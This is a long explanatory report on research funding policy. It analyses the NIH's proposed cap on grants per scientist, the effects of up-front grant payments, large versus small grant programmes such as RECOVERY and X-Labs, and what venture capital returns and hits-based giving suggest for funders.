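The NIH offered two ways to phase in a cap. Under the first, a scientist above the limit would give up one grant each time they renewed another. With a cap of two, someone with five grants would reach the limit after three renewals. To accept a new grant, the same scientist would have to give up four. The second option would bring everyone down to the cap within a year, which would release the money sooner but disrupt more research.

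A university could give up a grant by ending it at the end of its current budget year, or by asking the NIH to put another researcher in charge. In one of the NIH's examples, a scientist with four grants passes one to an assistant professor and lets another end early. Only ending a grant returns money to the NIH. If universities passed on half of their surplus grants, a cap of two grants per scientist would release about $1.8 billion instead of $3.5 billion. Passing on a grant gives money to another scientist, but the university chooses that scientist, and the money stays at the same university.

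### The responses, and no decision yet

Nearly 3,300 people and organisations replied by the 3 August deadline. According to the NIH, about 40% opposed the proposal, 32% had mixed views and 27% supported it, though the agency cautions that such replies are not a scientific survey. Its breakdown of the caps respondents preferred shows less opposition to limits than the 40% figure suggests.

| Preferred cap | Supporters | Mixed views | Opponents |
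|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 51% | 7% | under 1% |
| Three | 40% | 32% | 1% |
| Four | 5% | 44% | 33% |
| No cap | 0% | 4% | 50% |

Across the three groups, about two thirds of respondents named a cap and about a fifth wanted none. Some opponents who named four may only have been choosing the option they thought least harmful.

The Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology (FASEB), which had already recommended a limit on funding per scientist in 2015, supported a cap of three grants per scientist. *FASEB Supports NIH Research Project Grant Cap with Key Safeguards* (Cobb, 2026) explains that FASEB wanted the cap phased in through renewals, with a minimum transition period for everyone affected. It also asked for waivers for people who run shared resources such as biobanks and patient registries, and for jointly led grants to count as fractions of a grant.

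An example with three scientists, each capped at two grants, shows the case for counting shared grants as fractions. Working separately, they can lead six grants in total. If they lead every grant together and each one counts in full for all three, they can lead only two. Counting each shared grant as a third for each scientist brings the total back to six.

As of mid-November 2026, the NIH had not announced a policy on a cap. It had said only that the comments would inform its next steps. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes in federal research policy, includes NIH notices up to 16 November but none that adopts or abandons the proposal.

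### How a cap on grants can make them larger

If the NIH capped scientists at two grants each, a scientist who leads four grants of $400,000 a year could apply for two of $800,000 instead. The scientist would keep the same $1.6 million and do the same work, so the cap would reduce the number of grants without freeing money for anyone else. Respondents on both sides raised this problem.

Scientists who are below the cap but expect to approach it also have an incentive to request larger grants. If all remaining grants became about 15% larger, the increase would use up the whole $3.5 billion that a cap of two grants per scientist is supposed to free. The NIH would let applicants decide how much to request and rely on its institutes to examine the budgets. Two recent changes also encourage larger requests. Since September 2025 a scientist may submit only six applications a year, and since December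 2025 applicants no longer have to contact an institute before requesting $500,000 or more in direct costs for a single year.

A cap on the number of grants would also discourage small ones, because an R21, an exploratory grant of up to $275,000 over two years, would use up as much of a scientist's allowance as a programme grant worth millions. Around 670 respondents wanted to exempt small awards like these. The cap would not cover some kinds of large grant, because the NIH's list of RPGs omits the main grants for research centres. *The NIH is proposing a grant cap that could help some labs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that Donna Ginther, co-author of one of the studies the NIH cites, expects a cap to speed up a move to that kind of funding.

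The most popular alternative, with about 750 responses, was to cap the dollars each scientist could receive. A scientist at the limit would gain nothing by merging two grants. But the same limit might pay for a large group of computational biologists and only half of a clinical trial, which is why the NIH chose points in 2017. A dollar cap would also do little about the problem of attention that Alberts raised, since a scientist could still divide the money among many small projects.

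Under either kind of cap, a senior scientist could still name a junior colleague as the PI and continue to run the work. About 400 respondents suggested requiring each PI to spend a minimum share of their time on a grant. This would address attention more directly than a cap, but it depends on universities reporting people's time honestly.

### Who would use the money better

If a scientist leads three equal grants and has no other funding, a cap of two would move the third grant to somebody else. If the value of a scientist's work is a × x^b, where a is productivity, x is funding, and b sets how fast returns diminish, the effect on total output depends on b and on the new recipient's productivity and existing funding. The table gives the minimum productivity the new recipient needs, as a percentage of the first scientist's, for the move to raise total output.

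| Funding exponent b | New recipient had no funding | New recipient already had one such grant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 18% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 67% | 90% |

If the money a cap frees goes to people with no funding, the cap is beneficial even when they are considerably less able. If it becomes a second grant for people who already have one, the advantage shrinks and can easily disappear. An applicant whom the NIH turned down but who found some money elsewhere would fall between these two cases. A cap therefore works best with a rule about who receives the money, and the NIH can favour newcomers without a cap. The NIH (2026) announced that it supported a record 1,648 early-stage investigators with R01s or equivalent grants in the 2026 fiscal year, 25% above the ten-year average.

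The best argument against a cap is that a few scientists may be so productive that they should hold many grants. In the survey-based estimate in the previous section, the best division of money was about as unequal as the present one, although it gave the large budgets to different people. A cap treats an outstanding scientist with five grants the same as a mediocre one with five. The Good Science Project also quotes a friend who thinks that large laboratories can protect a group from its institution's pressures for a time.

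Ginther gives practical reasons why scientists seek multiple grants. Many medical schools expect their faculty to raise much of their own salary. Stanford's medical school, for example, generally expects research faculty to get 80% of their salary and benefits from outside sources by the end of their third year. A smaller laboratory may also have to close if a single grant is cancelled. Yet Ginther thinks a cap makes a lot of sense if the aim is to fund more young investigators, because experienced ones are more likely to win in peer review. When the NIH budget doubled between 1998 and 2003, grants became larger.

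Michael Lauer, whose office developed the 2017 index, told *Science* that it "makes sense to spread the wealth" but that a cap "fails to address the root problems". If salaries are one of those problems, a cap would leave medical schools with the same salaries to pay and fewer grants to cover them. They might then employ fewer scientists, which would partly undo the spreading of funds.

The Good Science Project suggests a lifetime limit on the grants a scientist can lead. Scientists who reached the limit could still work on grants that other people lead, so a famous scientist would have to put a younger colleague in charge. The project admits that some of these colleagues would be in charge in name only, and that the limit would hurt people whose best ideas come late.

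### When paying up front means fewer grants

While the NIH considered how to support more scientists, its move towards paying grants up front reduced the number of new ones. If a share f of new four-year grants is paid in full up front, the average new grant uses 1 + 3f years of funding in its first year. The NIH raised f from 10% to 25% in 2025, which increases that average from 1.3 to 1.75 years, so the same budget funds 26% fewer new grants.

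The budget is less tight the next year because the prepaid grants need no more money. The table extends Berg's arithmetic, assuming a constant budget and four-year grants of equal size. It compares the result with the total number of new and renewed awards that the AAMC reported.

| Fiscal year | Share of new RPGs paid up front | New grants in the model | New and renewed NIH awards |
|---|---|---|---|
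| 2024 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 2025 | 25% | 74 | 81 |
| 2026 | 22% | 99 | 98 |

The match is closer than the model's accuracy justifies, because nearly half of the prepaid grants in 2025 were R21s, which last only two years and cost little to prepay. The amount spent on prepayment gives a better estimate. The NIH committed $2.1 billion to prepaid RPGs in 2025, $1.1 billion more than in 2024. If 70% of the increase paid for later years, prepayment took about $0.8 billion from that year's new grants. Berg estimates that three quarters of the budget for grants in general is already promised. If the same was true of RPGs, roughly $6.6 billion was left for new ones, and prepayment took about 12% of it. RPG awards fell by about 23%, so up-front payment probably explains about half of the drop.

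In May 2026 Berg told Texas Public Radio (2026) that fewer scientists were getting grants. At the end of March, the NIH had made 54% fewer new and renewed awards than at the same point in 2024, but by September it had almost caught up. In the model, raising the share from 10% to 22% causes a one-time loss of about a fifth of a year's new grants. Raising it further would cause another loss, and returning to yearly payments would restore the lost grants.

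The total number of NIH awards kept falling, from about 64,000 in 2024 to 58,500 in 2025 and 56,600 in 2026, but this is a misleading guide to how many scientists have funding because it includes each yearly payment on a continuing grant. A four-year grant is counted in four yearly totals if it is paid in instalments, but in only one if it is prepaid.

A temporary loss can still do lasting damage if scientists leave during it. It can also make competition worse later. Berg predicts the number of applications from the NIH's inflation-adjusted budget in the two previous years:

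applications = c₁ × last year's budget + c₂ × the budget before that + c₃.

According to Berg, applications rise fastest a year or two after budget growth slows. After the doubling of the NIH budget ended in 2003, the success rate fell from more than 30% to about 20% within a couple of years, and it has stayed near that level. A cap on grants per scientist could increase applications too, because the newly funded scientists would hire people and apply for renewals. An extra 3,020 grants would therefore raise the success rate less in later years than in the first.

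### How the NIH could test a cap

Neither episode provides evidence about scientific output. The 2017 limit never took effect. The up-front payments began in a period of cancelled grants, delayed awards and a government shutdown, so nobody could attribute a later change in publications to them alone. They also changed when the NIH paid and how many people it could support at once, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if it moved money from large laboratories to small ones.

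Because the studies behind the cap show only correlations, the Good Science Project proposes that the NIH randomly assign applications to two tracks, one of which would favour new investigators and people with only one grant. After some years the NIH could compare the results of the two tracks.

Each track would need its own budget, because otherwise a grant won in one would take money from the other. Assigning scientists would be better than assigning applications, since one person may submit several. The comparison should also include everyone who applied, because comparing only the winners would miss what established laboratories lost when they failed to get a third or fourth grant.

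The effect on output might be modest. If the 13.3% of RPG money above a cap of two now produces its proportional share of output, and new recipients would produce 50% more with it, total output would rise by about 7%. The NIH would need about 3,300 scientists in each track to detect an effect of that size, by the calculation given earlier. Few funders could run a trial that large, but the NIH makes more than 15,000 new and renewed awards a year.

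## Programmes built on large grants and programmes built on small ones

The NIH's proposed caps rest on the view that a scientist's third or fourth grant adds little. Other funders have built programmes on the opposite view, that some research succeeds only when one team gets a lot of money.

### What a large grant can buy

Supporters of large grants often appeal to critical mass, the smallest combination of people, equipment and money that makes a project possible. In the versions of this argument that Aagaard and colleagues collected, a group that pools its money can buy an instrument that none of its members could afford alone, and can put a chemist, an engineer and a statistician to work on the same problem. Steady funding also helps the group keep trained staff, attract good recruits and take risks.

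Critical mass is the claim that a research group needs a minimum level of resources to be productive. Advocates of large grants often mention it alongside economies of scale, the stronger claim that output per dollar keeps rising as a group grows. The first claim can be true without the second, since a laboratory may need one electron microscope to work at all but gain almost nothing from another.

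Hicks and Katz, whom Aagaard and colleagues identify as the clearest supporters of concentration, argue that funders dislike inequality and so spread money more evenly than scientists' output justifies. The Canadian comparisons described earlier mostly count against concentration, because the number of papers usually rose more slowly than funding.

### COVID-19 drug trials

Clinical trials are the clearest case of research that needs scale. Researchers planned almost 700 trials with almost 400,000 participants in the first 100 days of the pandemic, according to *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic*. The mean was more than 500 participants per trial, but the median was only 120.

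The number of patients a trial needs depends on how many would die without the treatment. The second column of the table, taken from *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations*, gives the number needed in each arm (the group receiving one treatment) for an 80% chance of detecting a drug that cuts deaths by a quarter. The median arm in the randomised trials planned by 3 April 2020 had 134 patients. The last column is calculated with the standard formula for a trial with arms of that size.

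| Deaths without the drug | Patients needed per arm | Chance of detecting the effect with 134 per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,005 | 11% |
| 20% | 906 | 19% |
| 30% | 540 | 29% |
| 40% | 356 | 41% |
| 50% | 247 | 55% |

Three quarters of the planned arms had 300 patients or fewer, which is too few unless nearly half the patients die. Some of these trials measured other outcomes, such as recovery time, which can require fewer patients. *Analysis of clinical and methodological characteristics of early COVID-19 treatment clinical trials* reports that only three of the trials that measured deaths could have detected a halving of the death rate. That count assumes that 2% of patients die. Where 20% die, as in some hospital wards, about 200 patients per arm would be enough.

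Seven trials of the median size would enrol slightly more patients in total than one trial with 906 in each arm. Suppose 20% of patients die without a drug, and the drug cuts deaths by a quarter. The most likely result is that one of the seven trials detects the benefit and six do not, which leaves doctors without a clear answer. If the drug is useless, there is a 16% chance that at least one of the seven shows a significant benefit by luck, compared with 2.5% for the single large trial.

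Together, the seven small trials contain as much information as the large one if they give the same drug to similar patients and measure the same outcome. Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues (2022), in *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?*, found that many early trials did not quite meet these conditions. About 82% resembled an earlier trial in treatment, phase and type of patient, but some measured the time until death and others the death rate. Such differences make results hard to combine.

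Hutchinson and colleagues also judged whether trials were informative, meaning that they did not duplicate an earlier trial, had a sound design and could recruit their patients. Of the 194 trials they could judge on all three counts, 30% passed. Passing depends only partly on a trial's size. The most common design failure was a lack of blinding, where patients and doctors know who is getting the drug, and trials with several centres passed no more often than those with one. Recruitment was also a problem. One trial of the antiviral remdesivir in Wuhan stopped after 237 of its planned 453 patients, when the local outbreak subsided, and was inconclusive.

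### How RECOVERY settled the question

The RECOVERY trial, led by the University of Oxford, began in March 2020 with £2.1 million from two British public funders (UKRI, *The RECOVERY trial*). According to Wellcome's *RECOVERY*, a computer randomly assigned hospital patients to usual care alone or with an existing drug. The team tested several drugs at once, dropped those that failed and added new ones.

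By its second anniversary, RECOVERY had enrolled more than 47,000 people at nearly 200 hospital sites and produced ten results, the University of Oxford reported. Four treatments reduced deaths: the steroid dexamethasone, the arthritis drug tocilizumab, the anti-inflammatory baricitinib and, in some patients, an antibody combination. Six did not, including hydroxychloroquine, which doctors had used widely without good evidence. Dexamethasone cut deaths by a third among patients on ventilators and by almost a fifth among those receiving only oxygen, and Britain's National Health Service (NHS) adopted it within four hours of the announcement. Smaller trials of tocilizumab had given mixed results, and RECOVERY resolved the question by assigning 2,022 patients to the drug, according to UKRI's *Tocilizumab reduces deaths in patients hospitalised with COVID-19*.

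Part of the gain came from sharing a comparison group. Four separate trials with 906 patients per arm need 7,248 patients, while one trial that tests four drugs against a shared comparison group needs 4,530.

RECOVERY is stronger evidence for large trials than for large grants. It started with £2.1 million, not far above the $1.7 million of the NIH grants that Jacob and Lefgren studied. That was enough to begin because the trial used NHS staff and hospitals, and it received more money later. A funder could also reach enough patients by making many small grants to hospitals that agree to follow one protocol. RECOVERY was not blinded (James Lind Library's *The RECOVERY trial platform* calls it "open-label"), so it would have failed the design test that Hutchinson and colleagues used. Blinding matters less when the outcome is death, because nobody has to interpret it.

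### Centres of excellence

The Danish National Research Foundation funds centres of excellence, each a large grant to one research group for up to ten years. Bloch, Schneider and Sinkjær (2016), in *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, compared the centres' citation impact and shares of highly cited papers. Centres with larger grants did better overall, and centres generally improved over time. But over the ten years, performance fell in the largest centres and rose among the smaller half.

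The foundation did not assign grant sizes at random, so its largest grants may have gone to the strongest groups. That would explain why large centres did well. It could also explain why the largest declined, since a group that wins a huge grant after an exceptional run of papers will tend to return to its usual standard. The study compares centres only with one another, so it cannot show whether the same money would have done more as ordinary grants. The share of a centre's papers that are highly cited also does not measure how many papers it produced per krone. Sinkjær held a post at the foundation whose grants the study assessed.

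Bloch and Sørensen (2015), in *The size of research funding*, noted that several countries were turning to centres and larger project grants even though few studies had examined the consequences. Bloch, Kladakis and Sørensen (2023), in *Size matters! On the implications of increasing the size of research grants*, add that larger grants can increase inequality among researchers, institutions, regions and disciplines.

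Germany's Excellence Initiative was a national competition for large university grants. Subject fields with more professors and more outside funding were more likely to win, according to *Field size as a predictor of "excellence"*, and fields that won in the first phase were extremely likely to win again in the second. A later comparison would show that the winning fields are bigger and better funded than others, but much of that difference existed before the competition.

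### Canada's Foundation Grants

The Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the country's main public funder of medical research, introduced Foundation Grants in the mid-2010s. Each grant supported a scientist's whole programme of work, rather than separate projects, for up to seven years. The agency wanted to give strong researchers stability and freedom, and to spare them and their reviewers frequent applications.

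Reviewers for these grants judged mainly the scientist, including their leadership, productivity and vision. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a comparison of the agency's competitions in which the agency funded 13.9% of men's applications (199 of 1,427) and 9.2% of women's (64 of 698) under this kind of review. At the men's success rate, women would have won about 97 grants. In competitions where reviewers focused on the proposed research, success rates for men and women did not differ significantly.

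The agency announced in 2019 that it would end the scheme. It was concerned about who received the money, including the low success rates of women and early-career researchers, and did not base the decision on a finding that large grants produced less research. It could in principle have kept the large grants and changed the review, but reviewers of a seven-year grant for a whole programme have little to judge except the applicant's record, and the effects of a biased decision last for seven years.

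### The X-Labs initiative

In May 2026 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched X-Labs, a plan to spend $1.5 billion over ten years on independent research teams. The NSF expects to pay each selected team up to $1.5 million for a preparatory phase of 9 to 12 months. Teams that pass a review can then receive up to $50 million a year for two to three years, with a possible renewal. A team funded at the maximum would receive $150 million before any renewal, a tenth of the budget. By comparison, three new Science and Technology Centers, the NSF's established kind of large grant, will share $90 million over five years, or $6 million a year each.

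The NSF's reason for giving large, flexible grants to nontraditional teams is that universities and companies cannot easily build some technologies that whole fields would use, such as new scientific instruments. The work takes full-time people from several disciplines, and publications alone are not enough reward for it. The teams must control their own budgets, hiring and research direction, and be able to make decisions in days. In *NSF to Issue Large, 'Flexible' Grants to Nontraditional Teams* (Zhang, 2025), Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank that proposed a similar scheme, says that worrying about the next grant pushes scientists towards short-term, incremental projects. He also acknowledges that large awards make it more important to "bet on the right team".

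Paying in stages limits that risk less than it seems to. In the preparatory phase, every team must produce only plans for data, intellectual property, security, governance, milestones and budget. Technical milestones are optional, so the review may show more about whether a team is well organised than whether its technology will work. The next full review comes near the end of the main phase, when a team may have spent more than $100 million, though the NSF pays only for milestones it accepts.

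Each team must submit a small, a medium and a large budget, so that the NSF can see what extra money would buy. This requirement would be useful to any funder. Applicants for ordinary grants ask for one sum, so they seldom have to give this information. A team still has an incentive, though, to make the small budget look inadequate.

In December 2026 the NSF announced that it intends to fund seven preparatory awards for scientific instruments, the first of five topics. Together they will cost at most $10.5 million, less than one team would receive in three months at the maximum rate. There are no results yet. Even if the teams do well, it will be hard to know whether size or independence made the difference, as it was in the Howard Hughes comparison. Funding these teams also leaves less money for other research. R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund generational breakthrough*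 reports that the launch came while the agency faced a proposal to cut its budget by more than half, which would leave far less for ordinary grants.

### Small grants for untested ideas

From 1990 to 2006, the NSF's Small Grants for Exploratory Research scheme let staff fund untested ideas without outside review. Wagner and Alexander (2013), in *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, assessed the scheme through citations, a survey and expert interviews, and concluded that it had been highly successful in producing transformative research. Yet staff spent only about 0.6% of the agency's budget on it, well below the 5% the rules allowed.

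That restraint makes the scheme's success harder to interpret. If staff used it only for the most promising ideas they came across, spending eight times as much would have meant funding weaker ones. Surveys and citation counts also don't measure what the same scientists would have done without the money.

Fast Grants was a private fund for COVID-19 research that started in April 2020. Collison, Cowen and Hsu (2021), who ran it, report in *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* that it gave more than $50 million to about 260 projects, or roughly $190,000 each. In a survey of recipients, 64% said that the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said that the grant had sped up their work by a few months. In an emergency, a delay of that length can make a result useless. Recipients may exaggerate out of gratitude, but their answers suggest that small, quick grants can add more than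 the NIH grants in Jacob and Lefgren's study, where rejected applicants often found other money.

Denmark's Villum Experiment, which began in 2017, also makes small grants for unusual ideas, but its reviewers do not see the applicants' names. This is the reverse of the Canadian approach. It suits small grants better than large ones, because a funder can risk a modest sum on an idea without knowing whose it is, but would want to know who will manage $50 million.

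### What the evaluations compared

| Programme | What the evaluators measured | What they compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| RECOVERY | Deaths | Patients randomly assigned to usual care |
| Danish centres | Citation impact and highly cited papers | Centres of other sizes |
| Foundation Grants | Success rates of men and women | Competitions that judged the proposal |
| Small Grants for Exploratory Research | Citations, survey answers, experts' opinions | No matched group of unfunded scientists |
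| Fast Grants | Recipients' own accounts | What recipients thought would otherwise have happened |

RECOVERY has by far the best comparison group, but its random assignment tested drugs, not ways of funding research. The case for funding it instead of many small trials rests on sample-size calculations and on the questions those trials left unanswered. None of the other evaluations compared the value of a large grant with the value of several small grants that cost the same in total.

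The evidence for a real threshold is strongest where a funder can calculate it beforehand. A trial designed to detect a modest effect on deaths needs a known number of patients, and a project that depends on a particular machine needs enough money to buy it or time on someone else's. X-Labs is based on a less certain kind of threshold, the funding a team needs to put together a technology whose parts are useful only in combination. Nobody can calculate that minimum in advance, and a team has an incentive to overstate it. Ordinary laboratory work shows little sign of a threshold. In the British survey, the number of papers rose almost linearly with group size.

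Even when a project has a real minimum scale, it may not need a large grant, because laboratories can share a microscope and hospitals can share a trial protocol. If a funder can fund only 400 patients in a trial that needs 1,800, it should pay to enrol them in a larger trial run by someone else.

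## What venture capital records show, and what philanthropy took from them

Venture capitalists can put a value on each of their investments, which evaluators can seldom do for each grant in a programme. They buy shares in young companies, and when a company is sold, goes public or closes, they can calculate the return on each dollar they invested. Some philanthropists expect their own results to follow the same pattern as venture capital returns, so they are willing to back projects that will probably fail.

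### A few deals make most of the money

Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, studied all the American start-ups in a large commercial database that received their first early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% of them lost money for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, but these produced about half of all the money investors got back, including their original stakes.

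Many companies left no record of their final value, so Kerr and colleagues had to assume one. They valued companies sold at an undisclosed price at 1.5 times the amount invested, and companies that had raised no money for three years at a quarter of the amount invested. Other assumed values gave similar results. Kerr and colleagues also cite figures that Sahlman collected from eleven venture firms. Koh and Othman (2020), in *How Portfolio Size Affects Early-Stage Venture Returns*, cite the records of Horsley Bridge, a company that invests in venture funds.

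| Investments | Ended at a loss | Big winners | Big winners' share of gross return |
|---|---|---|---|
| American start-ups first funded in 1985–2009 | 55% | 6% returned more than 5 times the cost | About 50% |
| Sahlman's eleven early-stage firms | 64% | 8% returned more than 5 times the cost | About 60% |
| Horsley Bridge, more than 7,000 investments, 1985–2014 | – | 6% returned at least 10 times the cost | 60% |

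Venture records can make the average investment look much better than it was. Investors learn what a company is worth when it raises money, finds a buyer or goes public, and failing companies rarely do any of these. When Cochrane (2005) corrected for this bias, the estimated mean return fell from 698% to 59%.

Venture investors are poor at predicting which of their own companies will succeed. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one successful firm, which had invested more than $1 billion, gave each company when they first invested. The correlation between the score and the eventual return was 0.1. The scores cover only companies that the partners funded, so they do not show how good the partners were at choosing which companies to fund. Turning down a company can be a very large mistake. Bessemer, another leading venture firm, passed on the chance to invest in Google.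 Sequoia invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999 and had a stake worth more than $4 billion when it sold in 2005.

Returns are heavy-tailed even among profitable investments. Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, studied 1,808 early-stage investments on AngelList, a start-up investing platform. Among the profitable ones, the chance of returning more than z times the cost fell roughly as z^(−1.3), and 1% returned at least 22 times the cost, counting gains on paper. (Othman gives the exponent as 2.3, which is the exponent of the density and is one higher.) If research has a similar tail, the formula derived earlier implies that a funder who values only the best result gains from splitting its budget further as long as the funding exponent b is below about 0.77.

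### How many companies to hold

In *Startup Growth and Venture Returns*, Othman (2019) advised investors to back every credible deal at the seed stage, when a company first raises money from professional investors. In simulations of ten-year periods, fewer than 10% of investors did better than this policy, even when they had some skill at picking. According to Wccftech's *Investing Blindly and Aggressively Works Better than Passing on Most Deals*, the advice does not extend to later rounds, because returns drop steeply after a start-up's second year of funding.

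The argument was that an investor who misses the best seed deal will eventually fall behind someone who buys everything. This assumes a tail so heavy that the average return is infinite, which requires an exponent below 2 in Othman's notation. Six months later, Othman published an exponent of 2.3, which implies a finite average, so an investor who picks well enough can stay ahead despite missing some winners.

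Koh and Othman then examined the returns of 10,665 AngelList investors. Those with five or fewer companies had a median return of 0% a year, compared with 9.1% for those with more. Almost 90% of investors with at least 90 companies had gains, at least on paper, compared with fewer than half of those with three or fewer. Koh and Othman acknowledge that better investors may simply hold more companies, and most investors had not yet turned all their gains into cash. AngelList also had a commercial interest in the result, since it sold a fund that spread money across many start-ups.

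Koh and Othman found that both the mean and the median return rose with the number of companies in a portfolio, and took the rise in the mean as a sign of an extremely heavy tail. But they averaged annual rates of return, which favours large portfolios even when they earn no more money. Suppose two investors each put the same amount into a different company for five years. One loses everything, a return of −100% a year, and the other gets back four times the stake, a return of 32% a year. Their average is −34%. An investor who splits the money equally between the two companies doubles it and earns 15% a year, although the first two investors together also get back two dollars for each dollar invested.

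The same difficulty affects Othman's comparison of small portfolios with the whole market. Peter Thiel, who turned a $500,000 investment in Facebook into about $1.1 billion, has advised investors to choose seven or eight companies that could each return ten times the money. Othman drew random portfolios of ten from the 1,808 investments and found that an equal stake in all 1,808 beat 66% of them before fees and 74% after. Yet before fees, the random portfolios earn the same on average as the whole market, because the third that beat it do so by a wide margin. An investor who dislikes risk should prefer the whole market, but one who cares only about the expected total has no reason to unless fees differ.

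Farina, Arpaia and colleagues (2023), who work at a venture firm, simulated 100,000 funds at each portfolio size from 1 to 300 companies in *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction*, and found a best size under some conditions. If no company can return more than 50 times its cost, a fund's chance of doubling its money peaks at about 40 companies. With that cap, the average investment returns about 1.7 times its cost. Larger portfolios tend to land closer to that average, so a fund has a better chance of the unusual result it needs if its portfolio is small. If the cap is 200 times cost, the average return rises to about 2.1 times, and larger portfolios again improve the chance of doubling the fund's money.

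The best number of companies therefore depends on the investor's target, such as doubling the money, and on their skill. Farina and colleagues found that investors with better-than-average judgement gain more from a large portfolio, because it makes their advantage more reliable. In their example of investors with poor judgement, the average investment returns only about 85 cents per dollar. A large portfolio makes a loss nearly certain, so these investors are better off with few companies.

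*The Truth About Check Sizing* (Othman, 2025) compared each of more than 15,000 seed investments with the median amount its fund manager invested that year. Investments of less than half the median had the highest average multiple, 17% above that of typical ones, while investments of more than twice the median did only 1% better than typical ones. Managers say that when they invest less, it is usually because a popular company has limited room for each investor, not because they doubt the company.

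Othman tested whether managers could tell which companies deserved more money by shuffling each manager's investment amounts among the companies they had backed and comparing the real portfolio with 1,000 shuffled ones. Only 3 of 56 managers ranked above the 60th percentile both before 2020 and afterwards. Othman concludes that getting into sought-after deals matters more than spotting deals that others have missed. This also limits how far investors can follow the advice to buy everything, since the companies they most need to include have the least room for them.

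### Smaller first bets and larger later ones

Investors started to spread their first investments more widely when it became cheaper to test a company. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computing power, so an online business could find out whether anyone wanted its product without first buying servers. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) compared industries that benefited, such as software and online retail, with industries that did not, such as drugs and semiconductors. Its data cover 8,961 companies that received their first venture money between 2002 and 2010.

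First rounds in the industries that benefited became about 20% smaller relative to those in other industries. Each investor made nearly twice as many first investments per year, without a matching rise in later investments. Investors also took board seats less often and abandoned more companies after the first round. The total raised by companies that survived at least three years did not change, so the saving came entirely at the start.

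Ewens and colleagues explain the change with a simple model. An investor should make a first bet only if its chance of success is at least

cost of the first round / (value after success − cost of the second round).

In one of their examples, a company needs $4 million to reach its second round and $10 million more to reach a sale. Success in the first round gives it a 40% chance of selling for $100 million, which is worth $40 million, or $30 million after paying for the second round. The first investment is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 13.3%. If the first round costs only $2 million, a chance of 6.7% is enough. A cheaper first round therefore makes it worthwhile to fund companies that are less likely to succeed but just as valuable if they do.

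The data fit this explanation. Companies in the affected industries failed more often, but those that raised a second round had increases in value nearly 20% larger than similar companies elsewhere. The change also had drawbacks. Investors gave less guidance to founders, who were now younger and less experienced, and investment shifted towards fields where an early test is cheap and informative. A research funder that copied the approach across all its fields would probably favour software over fusion reactors for the same reason.

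Venture firms spread their first investments across many companies, then put more money into the few that do best. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf argue in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* that investors can learn a company's potential only through a sequence of investments. Suppose a $40 million fund puts $500,000 into each of 40 companies, adds $1 million to each of the ten that do best, and later adds $5 million to each of the best two. Ten companies have then received more than 60% of the money, and the top two have received nearly a third. Counting the companies in a venture portfolio therefore makes the money look more evenly spread than it is.

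Investing again in a company that has succeeded costs more. Farina and colleagues assume that a company's shares triple in price by its next major round, so a dollar invested then buys a third as much of the company. In their simulations, a fund that kept half its money for later rounds and invested again in every company did far worse than one that spent everything on first investments. A fund with 50 companies and no reserve had about the same risk of losing money as a fund with 90 companies and a 20% reserve. Farina and colleagues advise investing again only when the expected return is higher than that of any new company the fund could back, which applies the rule of equal marginal returns over time.

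### Hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, compared grantmaking to venture capital in a 2016 post on "hits-based giving". A hit is a rare success that accounts for a large share of a portfolio's value. Karnofsky wrote that the foundation was open to grants more than 90% likely to fail if their expected value was high enough. By this standard, a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

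Karnofsky gave three examples from the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which by some accounts saved more than a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early work on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors in the United States paid for long-term efforts that changed the legal profession. Karnofsky chose this last example for the size of the change, without judging whether it was good.

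Successes picked in hindsight are weak evidence of how often such grants fail. Karnofsky conceded this in a footnote, but answered that all these donors would probably have been on a short list of the prominent philanthropists of their day interested in the same issue. That makes the examples less likely to be flukes, though it doesn't cover how many other grants the donors made or what those achieved. Cochrane could correct venture returns for missing failures because the investments were on record, but nobody has a comparable list for philanthropy.

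The post rejects several principles that grantmakers often follow. Open Philanthropy would not require strong evidence, since ideas with strong evidence usually have funders already. It would not defer to expert opinion, though Karnofsky thought it a bad sign if no expert agreed. It would not expect to justify every decision convincingly in writing, because staff might then avoid grants that were hard to explain. Karnofsky also accepted some risk of conflicts of interest, because excluding friends' advice would have ruled out some of the people whose judgement the staff most valued.

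These views led Karnofsky to want as few people as possible deciding on each grant. A compromise among many people usually produces a reasonable decision but seldom one with an extraordinary upside. He wanted the person who knew most about a field to choose its grants, after answering hard questions from the foundation's leaders. This is nearly the opposite of peer review, in which one unenthusiastic reviewer can sink a proposal that the others love.

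In venture capital, a deal's popularity with other investors seems to be a mildly good sign. Othman (2025), in *Are “Consensus” Seed Rounds Better?*, found that the most expensive seed rounds did slightly better than others, and that small investments in crowded deals did better still. Philanthropists still have a reason to avoid popular projects, which can usually find money without them. But Karnofsky also warned that a project may lack other funders for good reason.

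*Hits-Based Giving*, published under the foundation's new name, Coefficient Giving, restates the idea more cautiously. It keeps the example of the two $1 million grants but replaces the earlier statement about grants more than 90% likely to fail with a general reference to work with "a high risk of failure". The foundation expects some grants to achieve nothing, many to do about as well as predicted, and a few to produce a disproportionate share of the good. This pattern is milder than the one in the venture records, where more than half of the companies lose money.

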